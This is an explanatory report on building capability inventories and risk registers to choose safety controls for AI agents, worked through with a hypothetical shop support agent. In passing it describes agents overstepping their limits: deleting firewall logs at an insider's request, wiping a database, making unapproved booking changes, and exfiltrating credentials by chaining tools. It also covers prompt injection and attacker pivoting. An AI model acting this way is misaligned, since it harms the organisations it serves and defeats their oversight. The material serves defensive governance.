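# Deriving safety controls for AI agents from their capabilities and risks

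## What an AI agent can do and how its capabilities are described

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. For example, an agent can send a letter about a refund and pay the refund, while a chatbot can only draft the letter. Because agents act on other systems, their mistakes can cost money or destroy data, and the people who build and run them need a way to decide which safety measures each agent requires. One way is for the developer to list the agent's capabilities, work out how each could go wrong, and choose controls to match, such as an approval step before payments or a read-only login to a database. Any capability the developer leaves off the list will get no control of its own.

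### Agents, tools and controls

There is no consensus on what counts as an AI agent, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, acknowledges. The framework instead describes features that agents commonly share: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real use by the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions. This broader definition is easier to apply to usage records, which show tool calls but often don't show planning.

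A tool is a function, program or service that the model can call to read from or act on other systems. The model only produces text, so to use a tool, it outputs a request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then picks another step or stops. Agents now access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which small programs called servers each offer one or more tools.

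A hypothetical support agent at an online shop has tools that let it read customer records, send email, issue refunds, delete a customer's records on request, and run scripts it has written itself. In response to a ticket about a missing parcel, it might look up the order, run a script on the courier's delivery data, refund the customer and email them, without anyone having specified those steps in advance.

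A control is a measure that makes a harmful action less likely or limits its damage. IMDA identifies three kinds as most relevant to agents. Access controls determine what the agent may see, use or change. Guardrails monitor and constrain its behaviour, for instance by detecting an unsafe instruction. Human approvals hold an action until a person approves it.

Least privilege, a core principle of access control, means that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives two everyday examples of agents with too many permissions: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In a longer scenario, an organisation gives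 an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An inventory of this agent's capabilities should record that it can write almost anywhere in the file system, not that its job is to install patches.

### Action-space and autonomy

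The range of actions an agent can take is distinct from its autonomy. IMDA calls this range the agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and how much people are involved.

An agent's action-space and autonomy can vary independently. For example, a software engineering agent with a small action-space and little autonomy can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open one. With a similarly small action-space but more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything. An agent with a large action-space can browse the web and modify files, but it has little autonomy if a person must approve each step or a fixed procedure dictates the order. An agent with a large action-space and a high degree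 of autonomy can write, test and deploy code on its own.

IMDA also distinguishes levels of human involvement. A person may review every action, or only significant ones such as writing to a database. With less oversight, the agent may stop only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or run without stopping and be audited afterwards.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction between an agent's action space, which its tools define, and its autonomy, which comes from its configuration. For example, the coding agent Claude Code can ask before each action or run through many steps from a single prompt, depending on its settings. Stein adds goal complexity, the ability to break a high-level aim into steps and keep to them over long periods. This ability depends on the model and its memory.

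Some measurements support treating risk and autonomy as separate dimensions. Anthropic had Claude score a sample of 998,481 tool calls for each, on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Automated checks on whether a computer system was running properly averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Claude estimated the scores from single calls, without the surrounding sequences, and nearly half of the sample came from software engineering. The scores are therefore better evidence of the spread of agent activity than of the danger of any one deployment.

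For the support agent, the distinction separates two remedies for bad refunds. Removing the refund tool shrinks the agent's action-space, while requiring staff to approve each refund reduces its autonomy without changing its action-space.

### The ARC framework's capabilities

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency GovTech, uses "capability" to mean a kind of action. AI researchers often use the word for how well a model performs, such as its score on a mathematics test. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources available to it. It contrasts them with affordances, a term taken from a 1991 paper by W. W. Gaver for properties of the environment that make actions possible.

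On this account, an agent's affordances include its language model, tools, instructions and memory, as well as the design of the whole system, such as how several agents connect, what access each one has, and what the monitoring records. Running code and altering another agent's permissions are capabilities. For the support agent, the payment provider's interface and the credentials it accepts are affordances, and issuing a refund is a capability. The agent loses this capability if the shop withdraws the credentials, even though the model has not changed. Moving to another payment provider would give the agent a new tool but leave it able to issue refunds.

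The ARC framework divides thirteen agent capabilities into three groups. Cognitive capabilities cover how the system plans and organises its work, interaction capabilities cover how it exchanges information with people and other systems, and operational capabilities cover what it does inside its computing environment.

| Group | Capability | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turn a broad instruction into steps, track progress and adjust |
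| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Assign subtasks to other agents and coordinate them |
| Cognitive | Tool use | Choose the best available tool for a subtask |
| Interaction | Natural language communication | Converse with users, explain and write prose |
| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Take in or produce images, audio or video |
| Interaction | Official communication | Publish messages that formally represent an organisation, without human oversight |
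| Interaction | Business transactions | Exchange money, services or commitments with outside parties |
| Interaction | Internet and search access | Search the internet for information |
| Interaction | Computer use | Control a screen, mouse and keyboard for a user |
| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Exchange data with external systems through their software interfaces |
| Operational | Code execution | Write, run and debug code |
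| Operational | File and data management | Create, read, modify, query and update files and databases |
| Operational | System management | Change configurations, computing resources and access settings |

The distinction between affordances and capabilities is sometimes unclear. Tools are a component, and therefore an affordance, while "tool use" is a capability, the skill of choosing among tools. Khoo and colleagues attribute this skill to an invented coding agent but not to an invented research agent, which has only a search tool and so has nothing to choose between. The definition of "official communication" includes autonomy, so an agent arguably loses this capability once a person must approve every outgoing message, even though its email tool is unchanged.

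Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for describing an agent by its capabilities rather than its tools, even though tools already have names and documentation. First, tools and actions do not match one to one. Several competing products all search the web, while a single server from the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Rules for each tool would therefore soon be obsolete or inconsistent. Second, capabilities let an organisation vary its scrutiny without a separate study of every system. The research agent has three capabilities (planning, conversation and internet search) and needs less scrutiny than the coding agent, which has seven, including code execution and system management. Third, people without technical training can understand risks that come from actions. For example, a finance manager who has never heard of an application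 interface can still judge what might happen when software pays people.

Stein's data strongly support the argument about tools. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, far too many for a governance team to write a rule for each. The share of new servers built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The case for varying scrutiny is weaker if scrutiny depends on the number of capabilities. Khoo and colleagues call systems with more capabilities "inherently riskier", particularly where the capabilities have a significant impact, but an agent whose only capability is paying suppliers may do more harm than one that plans, chats and draws pictures. They support the capability approach with reasoning and worked examples, and leave empirical validation of the framework's risks and controls to future work.

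### Describing a single action

ARC capabilities are broad. File and data management, for example, covers both reading one spreadsheet and rewriting a customer database, which require different controls. An inventory therefore needs to describe each action more specifically.

Experts have not agreed on one way to classify the tools an AI agent can use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards agency's summary of a workshop with about 140 experts, reports seven ways, including by what the tool does, what it can access, how severe the possible harm is, and how easily people can observe its effects. The participants did not settle on any of them, and some favoured combining several. For choosing controls, four properties matter most: whether the action reads or writes, which system it touches, whether anyone can undo it, and how much depends on it.

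An agent that can only read from a database cannot damage it. Reading still carries risk when the material is sensitive, which explains how medical records scored in Anthropic's sample. NIST divides write access into constrained writing, such as filling in fields in one application, and open-ended writing, such as controlling a whole computer.

IMDA distinguishes tools by the system they act on. Some are confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems running code can reach), some touch the organisation's internal systems, and some reach external services. NIST sorts environments by whether the agent can trust them. The system affects both what an action might damage and what information it returns to the agent. A web page or an incoming email can contain a prompt injection, text that tries to make the agent follow someone else's instructions,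 so even a tool that only reads the open web can change what the agent does next.

Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends on its effects outside the software as well as on whether the software can undo it. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can move it, but an email to an outside party has already reached someone, and a contract or sale creates obligations that remain after the database is corrected. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not restore the customer's place, even though deleting an entry looks like a small write to a booking database.

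Consequence is the hardest of the four to standardise. Stein approximates it with O\*NET, a US database of occupations that rates the impact of workers' decisions from 0 to 100, and treats tools for occupations rated above 75 as high-stakes. This works for comparing thousands of tools, but it doesn't show whether a mistaken £20 refund matters less to a particular shop than a mistaken email.

Some tools come with part of this description attached. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets tool makers add four labels: whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. If a label is missing, it defaults to the riskier value. The labels are only hints, and a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. A developer can use them to draft an inventory, but someone must then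 check it against the permissions each tool actually holds.

### Two worked schemes

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose twelve classes of action and grade them by reversibility and consequence.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
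| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate, reconcile in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Recommendations, escalations | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer-record updates | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
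| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer, settle a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity, submit returns | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
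| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, grant credentials to another agent | Amplifying |

The order does not strictly follow reversibility, since a bounded transaction (A8) is easier to undo than a message to a customer (A7). A11 and A12 come last because they can expand what the agent, or agents it creates, can do afterwards. Reading has no reversibility grade only because Hsu and colleagues exclude data leaks through security flaws from their scope. They record data sensitivity separately and accept that it can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent.

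Under this scheme, each agent has a list of classes it may use and a list of classes it may not. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, a coding agent may read code, run tests, draft changes and open a pull request, which is a proposal to change shared code. It may not merge the change, deploy it, alter access controls or touch secrets. Listing prohibited actions instead of leaving them out records that someone considered them and ruled them out, and an auditor can compare the list with the agent's credentials. Hsu and colleagues also observe that, on the action scale alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

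The scheme fits a bank better than a shop. For the support agent, sending email is A7 and issuing refunds is A9, or A8 if the payment provider allows cancellation. Deletion has no class of its own. The closest classes cover internal writes, which the scheme grades as reversible or semi-reversible, but erasing a customer's records may be neither. Running a script the agent wrote could fall into almost any class, depending on what the script does.

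Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes actions one tool call at a time. AgentTrust is an open-source program that sits between an agent and its tools and assesses each call before it runs. It needs every call in the same form, so Yang defines an action as a tuple of seven fields, a = (τ, κ, δ, π, ρ, σ, θ). An invented deletion by the support agent would fill them like this:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
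|---|---|---|
| τ | Type of action | Database query |
| κ | Name of the tool | delete_record |
| δ | Description in ordinary language | Delete the records of customer 4471 at her request |
| π | Parameters | customer = 4471 |
| ρ | Raw payload: the exact command, address or query | DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4471 |
| σ | Session (optional) | Ticket 8802 |
| θ | Time | 1 December 2026, 10:32 UTC |

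The type is one of eleven: reading a file, writing a file, deleting a file, running a shell command, making a network request, executing code, querying a database, calling another program's interface, accessing credentials, changing system configuration, or unknown. Risk has a separate scale of none, low, medium, high and critical.

Recording both the description and the payload is useful because the two may not match. If the query in the example left out the customer number, the command would empty the whole table, but the description could stay the same. The type would not reveal the difference either, since looking up a record and erasing it are both database queries. Yang's types classify actions by technical means, so an email and a refund may both appear as calls to another program's interface. The classes of Hsu and colleagues follow business meaning, so they separate the email from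 the refund but do not cover the script. A developer needs both kinds of description to know what the support agent can do.

### Why an inventory can be incomplete

An agent's possible actions are easy to list when its tools are narrow. A tool that transfers one cryptocurrency can only do that. But a shell, which accepts typed commands to the operating system, lets an agent do anything those commands can do, and a browser lets it do anything a logged-in person could do on a website. IMDA treats agents that operate a whole computer as a large expansion of the action-space because they don't need anyone to have defined a tool for the task.

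General-purpose tools also give an agent several routes to the same capability. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or code execution with the right access tokens. If a developer removes the dedicated tool but leaves the browser logged in, the agent can still reach the Drive. The problem is growing. Tools that modify their environment rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, which Stein attributes to general-purpose tools for browsers and computers. These figures are based on downloads, so they don't measure how often agents called the tools.

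Combining tools creates further gaps. The Model Context Protocol project notes that the risk of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. Yang gives an example in which an agent reads a settings file that may hold passwords, re-encodes the contents, and sends them to an outside address. Each step is ordinary in software work. The support agent can read records, process them in a script and send email, so it can export the customer database, although none of its tools is meant for that. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated.

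Several agents together can do things that none of them can do alone. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. An inventory of each agent's capabilities would not show that together they can make a payment from start to finish, so Hsu and colleagues would record and test the combined action at the level of the whole system. Connections also extend what an attacker can reach. In another scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, and grants it broad access without a proper review. An attacker who takes over the component gains account-management functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

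Organisations with a mix of older systems may struggle even to list their agents' tools. Hsu and colleagues say that a deployment deserves close scrutiny if its owners cannot produce this list, whatever level of autonomy they claim for the deployment. A list of intended uses is little help for a shell or script runner, because the agent can use the tool in other ways. It is more reliable to record the limits of the environment: which files the code can open, which network addresses it can contact, and which credentials it can find.

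### The support agent's inventory

Besides the actions below, the support agent has three ARC capabilities that don't by themselves change anything outside the agent: planning, tool use and natural language communication. The inventory is based on the assumptions that the agent sends email without review and that its scripts have no fixed limits yet.

| Action | ARC capability | Access and system | Can anyone undo it? | Nearest financial-services class | Possible consequence |
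|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | File and data management | Read, internal | Nothing to undo, but nobody can recall a leak | A1 | Exposure of personal data |
| Send email | Official communication | Write, external | Hardly; a correction can follow | A7 | False promises, or data sent to the wrong person |
| Issue refunds | Business transactions | Write, external payment provider | Only within a cancellation window | A8 or A9 | Lost money |
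| Delete records on request | File and data management | Write, internal | Only from a backup | None exact; A5 or A6 | Permanent loss of the wrong records |
| Run its own scripts | Code execution | Whatever the environment and credentials allow | Depends on the script | None fixed | Any of the above, in bulk |

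## How a register links each capability to risks and controls

The support agent's inventory lists its possible actions, but the shop still has to work out what could go wrong with each one and which controls to add. The ARC framework does this with a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk a source and recommended controls. Developers look up their agent's capabilities in the register instead of thinking up risks from scratch. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that IMDA's national framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls, so ARC's influence may extend beyond GovTech.

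The method has six steps:

1. Declare the system's capabilities.
2. Look up the risks that the register attaches to those capabilities, and add the risks that apply to every agent.
3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood.
4. Set aside any risk whose scores fall short of the organisation's thresholds.
5. Adopt or adapt the recommended controls for the risks that remain.
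6. Judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place, and add measures if it is still too high.

Khoo and colleagues divide this work between developers and a central governance team. Developers list their system's capabilities, risks and controls on a form. The central team sets the thresholds, checks the forms and keeps the register up to date. A capability counts for the whole system even if only one of its agents has it, according to GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide to applying the framework.

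### How the register describes a risk

Each risk has three parts. The element is the part of the system that the risk comes from, which can be a capability, a component such as the model or its tools, or a design feature such as access rights. The failure mode is how things go wrong, whether the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The hazard is the resulting harm. Four hazards concern security and cover data, applications, infrastructure and access rights. Another five concern safety, including crime, discriminatory content and misinformation.

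Khoo and colleagues give three examples:

| Risk | Element | Failure mode | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries | File and data management | Agent failure | Security: applications, infrastructure |
| A malicious website plants a prompt injection | Internet and search access | External manipulation | All security and safety hazards |
| A tool does not check who is asking before a privileged action | Tools | Tool malfunction | Security: access rights |

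The three parts also work as prompts for finding risks. For the support agent's refunds, the shop can ask how the model might pay the wrong amount, how a customer might trick it into paying, and what happens if the payment provider's system times out and the agent pays twice.

The framework has twenty elements (four components, three design features and thirteen capabilities) and three failure modes, which gives sixty pairs to consider. Some pairs make no sense because, for example, instructions cannot malfunction in the way a tool can. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register credible and short, but it excludes a new kind of failure until it happens or a researcher demonstrates it. GovTech Singapore partly makes up for this by asking teams to imagine the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctions or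 someone misuses it.

The paper's draft register lists 46 risks. Eighteen come from components and design and apply to every agent. An earlier version, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, called these "baseline risks". The other 28 come from capabilities. File and data management has four: unintended deletion, database overload, exposure of sensitive data, and prompt injection through files. The largest group has six risks and covers harmful, false or otherwise unsuitable content. The register lists this group under multimodal generation, but Khoo and colleagues also apply it to an agent that only writes text.

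### Scores and thresholds

The impact scale runs from minimal to catastrophic, and the likelihood scale from very rare to very likely. Impact depends on the system's domain and use, how critical it is and how sensitive its data is. For example, an invented fact might be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal document. Likelihood depends more on the failure itself, including how easily an attacker can repeat an attack and how much access the attack requires, although an organisation's general security can lower the likelihood.

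The organisation then sets one threshold for impact and another for likelihood. A risk with impact I and likelihood L is relevant only if

I ≥ T_I and L ≥ T_L,

where T_I and T_L are the two thresholds. Only relevant risks require controls from the register. A cautious organisation chooses low thresholds and manages more risks directly.

### Three levels of control

Khoo and colleagues sort the controls into three levels:

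| Level | Name | What developers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cardinal | Adopt it as written | Run the agent's code only in an isolated environment, with network access blocked by default |
| 1 | Standard | Adopt it or adapt it meaningfully | Have a person approve destructive changes to files and databases |
| 2 | Best practice | Consider it for high-risk systems | Ask for confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message, when a payment looks suspicious |

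The levels rank controls by importance, not by how well they work. For example, one cardinal control puts markers around untrusted text and instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. This is a prompt-layer control, so it fails whenever the model ignores the instruction. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a vendor's copy of the December 2025 register, reproduces the control's description, including a warning that the control is not a complete defence.

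The ranking is also uneven in places. Human approval for high-impact actions is a standard control in one entry, while human confirmation for high-impact or irreversible tool actions is cardinal in another. A developer could reasonably read these as the same control. GovTech Singapore treats controls as less binding than the paper does, recommending a "comply-or-explain" approach in which a team may depart from a control if it gives a reason.

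### The Researcher

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to the invented agents introduced earlier, a research agent called the Researcher and a coding agent called the Vibe Coder. The Researcher takes a question, clarifies its scope, plans the work, searches the web and writes a report. Khoo and colleagues count 38 risks applicable to this agent and find 10 of them relevant, using thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Those 10 risks lead to 17 controls.

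In the main text, they score one risk, prompt injection through malicious websites. Its impact is 4 because a manipulated agent could cause harm beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. Its likelihood is 5 because the attack has worked in several real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system. Both scores reach their thresholds, so the team has to adopt or adapt three controls: a filter that detects injection attempts, a step that neutralises hidden instructions in web pages before the model reads them, and structured search services in place of raw web pages.

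An appendix scores the Researcher's other risks. A selection shows how the thresholds work:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Relevant? | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or false content | 4 | 5 | Yes | Accuracy is the point of the system |
| Controversial content | 3 | 4 | Yes | Users may ask about any topic |
| Reproducing copyrighted content | 3 | 2 | No | No demonstrations with web search agents |
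| Revealing personal information | 2 | 3 | No | The agent finds only what is already public |
| Compromised model | 3 | 1 | No | The model comes from a trusted provider |

### The Vibe Coder

The Vibe Coder lets people without technical training build simple web apps by describing them. It writes the code, runs the app for the user to preview, and deploys it to a staging environment, a test system that the app's eventual users do not rely on. Khoo and colleagues count 48 applicable risks, 25 of which are relevant when the threshold for both scores is 3.

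One of these risks is that the agent overwrites or deletes files or database tables. Khoo and colleagues rate its impact as 3 because losing files would seriously damage the system, but the app never leaves the staging environment. They rate its likelihood as 4 because similar tools have failed in this way, citing a July 2025 case in which the coding tool Replit wiped a software company's database. The risk therefore counts as relevant under these scores.

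The likelihood score is debatable. Khoo and colleagues also describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce, which could justify a score of 2, and that score would exclude the risk. The method has no rule for scoring likelihood from one well-known incident, so two careful teams could reach opposite results.

The totals of 10 and 25 relevant risks cannot be compared directly either. The Vibe Coder has more capabilities, but its company also set a lower threshold for likelihood, so some of the difference reflects the company's caution rather than the agent.

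### Errors in the published figures

Several of these figures do not match the register printed with them. An agent cannot have 48 applicable risks from a register of 46. Counting the entries for each agent's capabilities, plus the eighteen that apply to every agent, gives lower totals:

| Figure | Main text | Appendices |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher: applicable risks | 38 | 28 |
| Researcher: relevant risks | 10 | 9 |
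| Researcher: controls | 17 | 17 |
| Vibe Coder: applicable risks | 48 | 37 |
| Vibe Coder: relevant risks | 25 | No table of scores |

The main text also lists the Researcher's ten relevant risks by number, but the table of scores marks only three of them as relevant (RISK-003, RISK-034 and RISK-035). Of the other seven, the table marks RISK-009 and RISK-017 as not relevant. RISK-023, RISK-036 and RISK-038 belong to capabilities that the Researcher does not have, and RISK-053 and RISK-054 do not exist, since the register ends at RISK-046. The table also mistakenly rates the lack of decision records twice and leaves out runaway feedback loops between agents.

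The main text probably refers to an earlier, longer register. The online version, GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register*, has 46 risks and 88 controls, which matches the appendices. The 2026 conference version by Khoo and colleagues still repeats the old totals and risk numbers, and refers readers to the website for the register. The appendix figures are the ones to use for checking the examples.

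A more serious problem is that the paper's table pairs many risks with a control that belongs to a different risk. The entry for toxic or hateful content, for example, recommends declining requests for medical, financial or legal advice. The entry for prompt injection through malicious files recommends favouring search results from reliable websites. The control that belongs there, a filter for injection attempts, is numbered one lower. Someone probably renumbered the controls without updating every reference to them. LatticeFlow's copy, which has 108 pairs, reproduces the same faulty ones.

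These faults change what the Researcher's team would build. The nine relevant risks do lead to 17 controls in the printed table, so that total is correct. But one of the 17 limits which resources the agent may reach through computer use, a capability the Researcher lacks. The list also omits the control for reducing invented content, one of the Researcher's most serious risks. Because each control's description explains the problem it addresses, developers can use the descriptions to match controls to risks until GovTech corrects the references.

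### The support agent in the register

The support agent has seven capabilities. Three of these (planning, tool use and natural language communication) bring nine risks, and the other four, which are behind its main actions, bring ten more. Another eighteen risks apply to every agent, for a total of 37. The Vibe Coder also has seven capabilities and 37 risks, but its risks include changing system settings, while the support agent's include paying out money, so comparing the totals helps little in judging which agent is more dangerous.

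The table below takes one risk for each of the support agent's main actions and matches the controls by their descriptions.

| Action | Risk | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Exposure of sensitive data | Detect personal information in what the agent reads (standard); give no access to personal data unless strictly required (best practice) |
| Send email | Inaccurate promises | Have a person approve messages on sensitive matters (cardinal); keep to approved templates (cardinal); offer another way to ask questions (standard) |
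| Issue refunds | Unauthorised transactions | Get explicit confirmation from the user (standard); confirm suspicious payments through a separate channel (best practice) |
| Delete records | Unintended deletion | Give no write access unless strictly necessary (standard); have a person approve destructive changes (standard); keep recoverable copies (cardinal) |
| Run scripts | Vulnerable or malicious code | Isolate the code and block its network access by default (cardinal); review all code before it runs (cardinal); scan it for known vulnerabilities (cardinal) |

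The shop would still have to interpret these recommendations. For a refund, the "user" who confirms could be the customer or a member of staff, but only confirmation by staff protects the shop, because the customer wants the money and staff can check the claim. Recoverable copies protect against a mistaken deletion, but a customer who asks the shop to erase her data presumably does not want it to keep a copy indefinitely. Reviewing every script would remove much of the benefit of an agent that writes its own, but under the paper's rules the shop may not relax this control because it is cardinal.

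### What the thresholds leave out

A rule that requires controls only when both scores reach their thresholds will leave some unlikely but severe risks without any. With the Researcher's thresholds of 3 and 4, for example, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 needs no controls.

GovTech Singapore's own developer guide includes an example with a different rule, in which the team multiplies impact by likelihood and keeps risks that score above 9 (3 × 3). The invented scores below show how the choice of rule would affect the support agent.

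| Invented risk | Impact | Likelihood | Thresholds 3 and 4 | Thresholds 3 and 3 | Product above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script erases the customer database | 5 | 2 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept (10) |
| The agent refunds the wrong amount | 3 | 4 | Kept | Kept | Kept (12) |
| An email promises a discount that does not exist | 3 | 3 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped (9) |
| An email has the wrong tone | 2 | 5 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept (10) |
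| A thief uses leaked credentials to empty the shop's account | 5 | 1 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped (5) |

Suppose losing the customer database would cost the shop £500,000 and has a 2% chance of happening in a year, so the expected loss is £10,000 a year. Suppose the agent also makes 200 refund errors a year at £20 each, which cost £4,000 in total. With thresholds of 3 and 4, the shop would have to control the refund errors but not the loss of the database, even though the database has the larger expected loss.

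Multiplying the scores keeps the risk of losing the database but still drops the theft. It also gives an email in the wrong tone the same score as the loss of the database, 10. The numbers 1 to 5 only put harms in order, and a harm rated 5 may be thousands of times worse than one rated 1. A simple addition to either rule would be to keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems. The shop could instead lower its likelihood threshold to 2, but it would then have to manage moderate risks that rarely happen.

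Another weakness is that some scores already reflect controls. Khoo and colleagues rate untrusted text in the Researcher's instructions as unlikely because markers separate that text from the system's own instructions, but those markers are the cardinal control for this risk. The low score makes the risk irrelevant, so the control never appears on the team's list of requirements. A developer could later remove the markers without breaking any recorded requirement. It would be safer to score each risk as if its controls were absent, or to record every control that a low score depends on.

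The same practice weakens the protection that every agent should receive. Khoo and colleagues describe the risks from components and design as the basis for minimum standards across all agents. In the Researcher's table, only three of these eighteen risks pass the thresholds, and the example requires controls only for risks that pass. The paper does not explain whether a cardinal control still applies when its risk does not pass, so an organisation that wants a minimum standard for all agents has to require cardinal controls regardless.

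### Residual risk

Khoo and colleagues name two common sources of residual risk: weak controls and interactions between capabilities. A filter trained on past prompt injections, for example, may miss a new kind. And because developers look up each capability separately in the register, they are not shown risks that require two at once. The shop would have to notice for itself that the support agent can email customer records to a stranger.

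GovTech Singapore offers no standard template for this step because the answer depends heavily on the use. It suggests asking where harm could occur despite the controls and what limits those controls have. Its worked example is a fact-checking system that GovTech staff built from six agents, which break a text into claims, search the web and an internal knowledge base, and judge the evidence.

The guide scores 35 risks for this system and keeps six, which lead to 13 different controls. Deletion of database tables scores only 1 for both impact and likelihood, since the system has no write access. Unreliable web sources score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. With the controls in place, the team still identifies three residual risks:

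- Sophisticated prompt injections could get past the filters, so the team will monitor the system's calls and outputs for unusual activity.
- An early false claim could spread through later checks, so the team will collect users' feedback and compare it with the system's reasoning.
- The system could trust a poor source on a specialised subject, so the team will begin with small pilots in which experts check its answers.

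This is a more useful example than the Researcher and the Vibe Coder, which stop at the controls. It turns each remaining worry into a task, and its controls match their risks. But the guide does not score the risks again after adding the controls, or define how much residual risk is acceptable. The decision to launch is still a judgement, and an auditor would find little in the register to check it against.

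### Evidence that the method works

Without an empirical evaluation of ARC itself, the best available evidence concerns a tool that automates the procedure. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web application that produces a risk assessment from a description of an agent or a link to its code. One language model proposes the agent's capabilities. Ordinary software then looks up the risks and controls, and a stronger model scores each risk and explains the score. The tool prompts users to check and correct the models' output.

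Foo and colleagues tested it in a small pilot with governance and engineering staff at their own organisation, who used it on real systems under consideration for deployment. Participants rated it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All agreed that it cut assessment time by more than half. One reported that it had missed a capability.

Missing a capability is a serious error in this method, because the assessment then also omits every risk and control attached to it. The pilot measured participants' opinions of the assessments, not what happened to the agents afterwards. It is reasonable evidence that staff find the procedure quick and clear, but it does not show whether two teams would give the same system the same scores, or whether agents with the recommended controls cause less harm. Faulty pairings of risks and controls are a particular concern for a tool like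 this, because it follows the references between them automatically.

### From a capability profile to working rules

In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) of IBM propose a similar way to derive controls from capabilities, but they tie the register more closely to the software that runs the agent. They first divide the agent's work into planning, acting, observing and reflecting, and list the tools and data available at each stage. They then match these capabilities to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, and add risks specific to agents. The resulting register links each capability to a risk, a category and a concrete scenario.

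An invented healthcare agent has access to patient records, which creates the risk that it leaks identifiable data while summarising a case. It also runs code to check drug interactions, so malicious input could produce a false "safe" result. One entry covers the risk that a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent together authorise a prescription without the required oversight. ARC has entries for errors that spread between agents, but it leaves most combinations of capabilities to the residual risk step.

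Khan and colleagues derive three kinds of control from this register. Each tool gets its own sandbox with explicit access rules. Each category of risk gets a rule that software checks before a tool runs. Actions that the register marks as critical go to a person, who can approve, change or refuse them. The healthcare agent can therefore read patient records but not alter them, it can contact only approved medical databases, and a clinician must approve any change in treatment.

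The sample register has no scores or thresholds, so a rare disaster is not excluded for having a low likelihood score. But the register also gives a team no way to decide which risks to deal with first. ARC is easier to apply across a large organisation, because developers can take controls from a shared catalogue. AGENTSAFE requires more engineering for each agent, but its rules can block an action while the agent is running.

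Some risks are much easier to write rules against than others. Software can enforce a read-only login exactly, but it is harder to write a rule against plan drift, Khan and colleagues' term for an agent gradually moving away from its task. They propose comparing the agent's current goals with its declared ones and stopping it if, for example, it was summarising one patient's record and starts querying the whole database. That jump is easy to detect, but a gradual move from established treatments to speculative ones, the scenario in their own register, would be much harder to catch.

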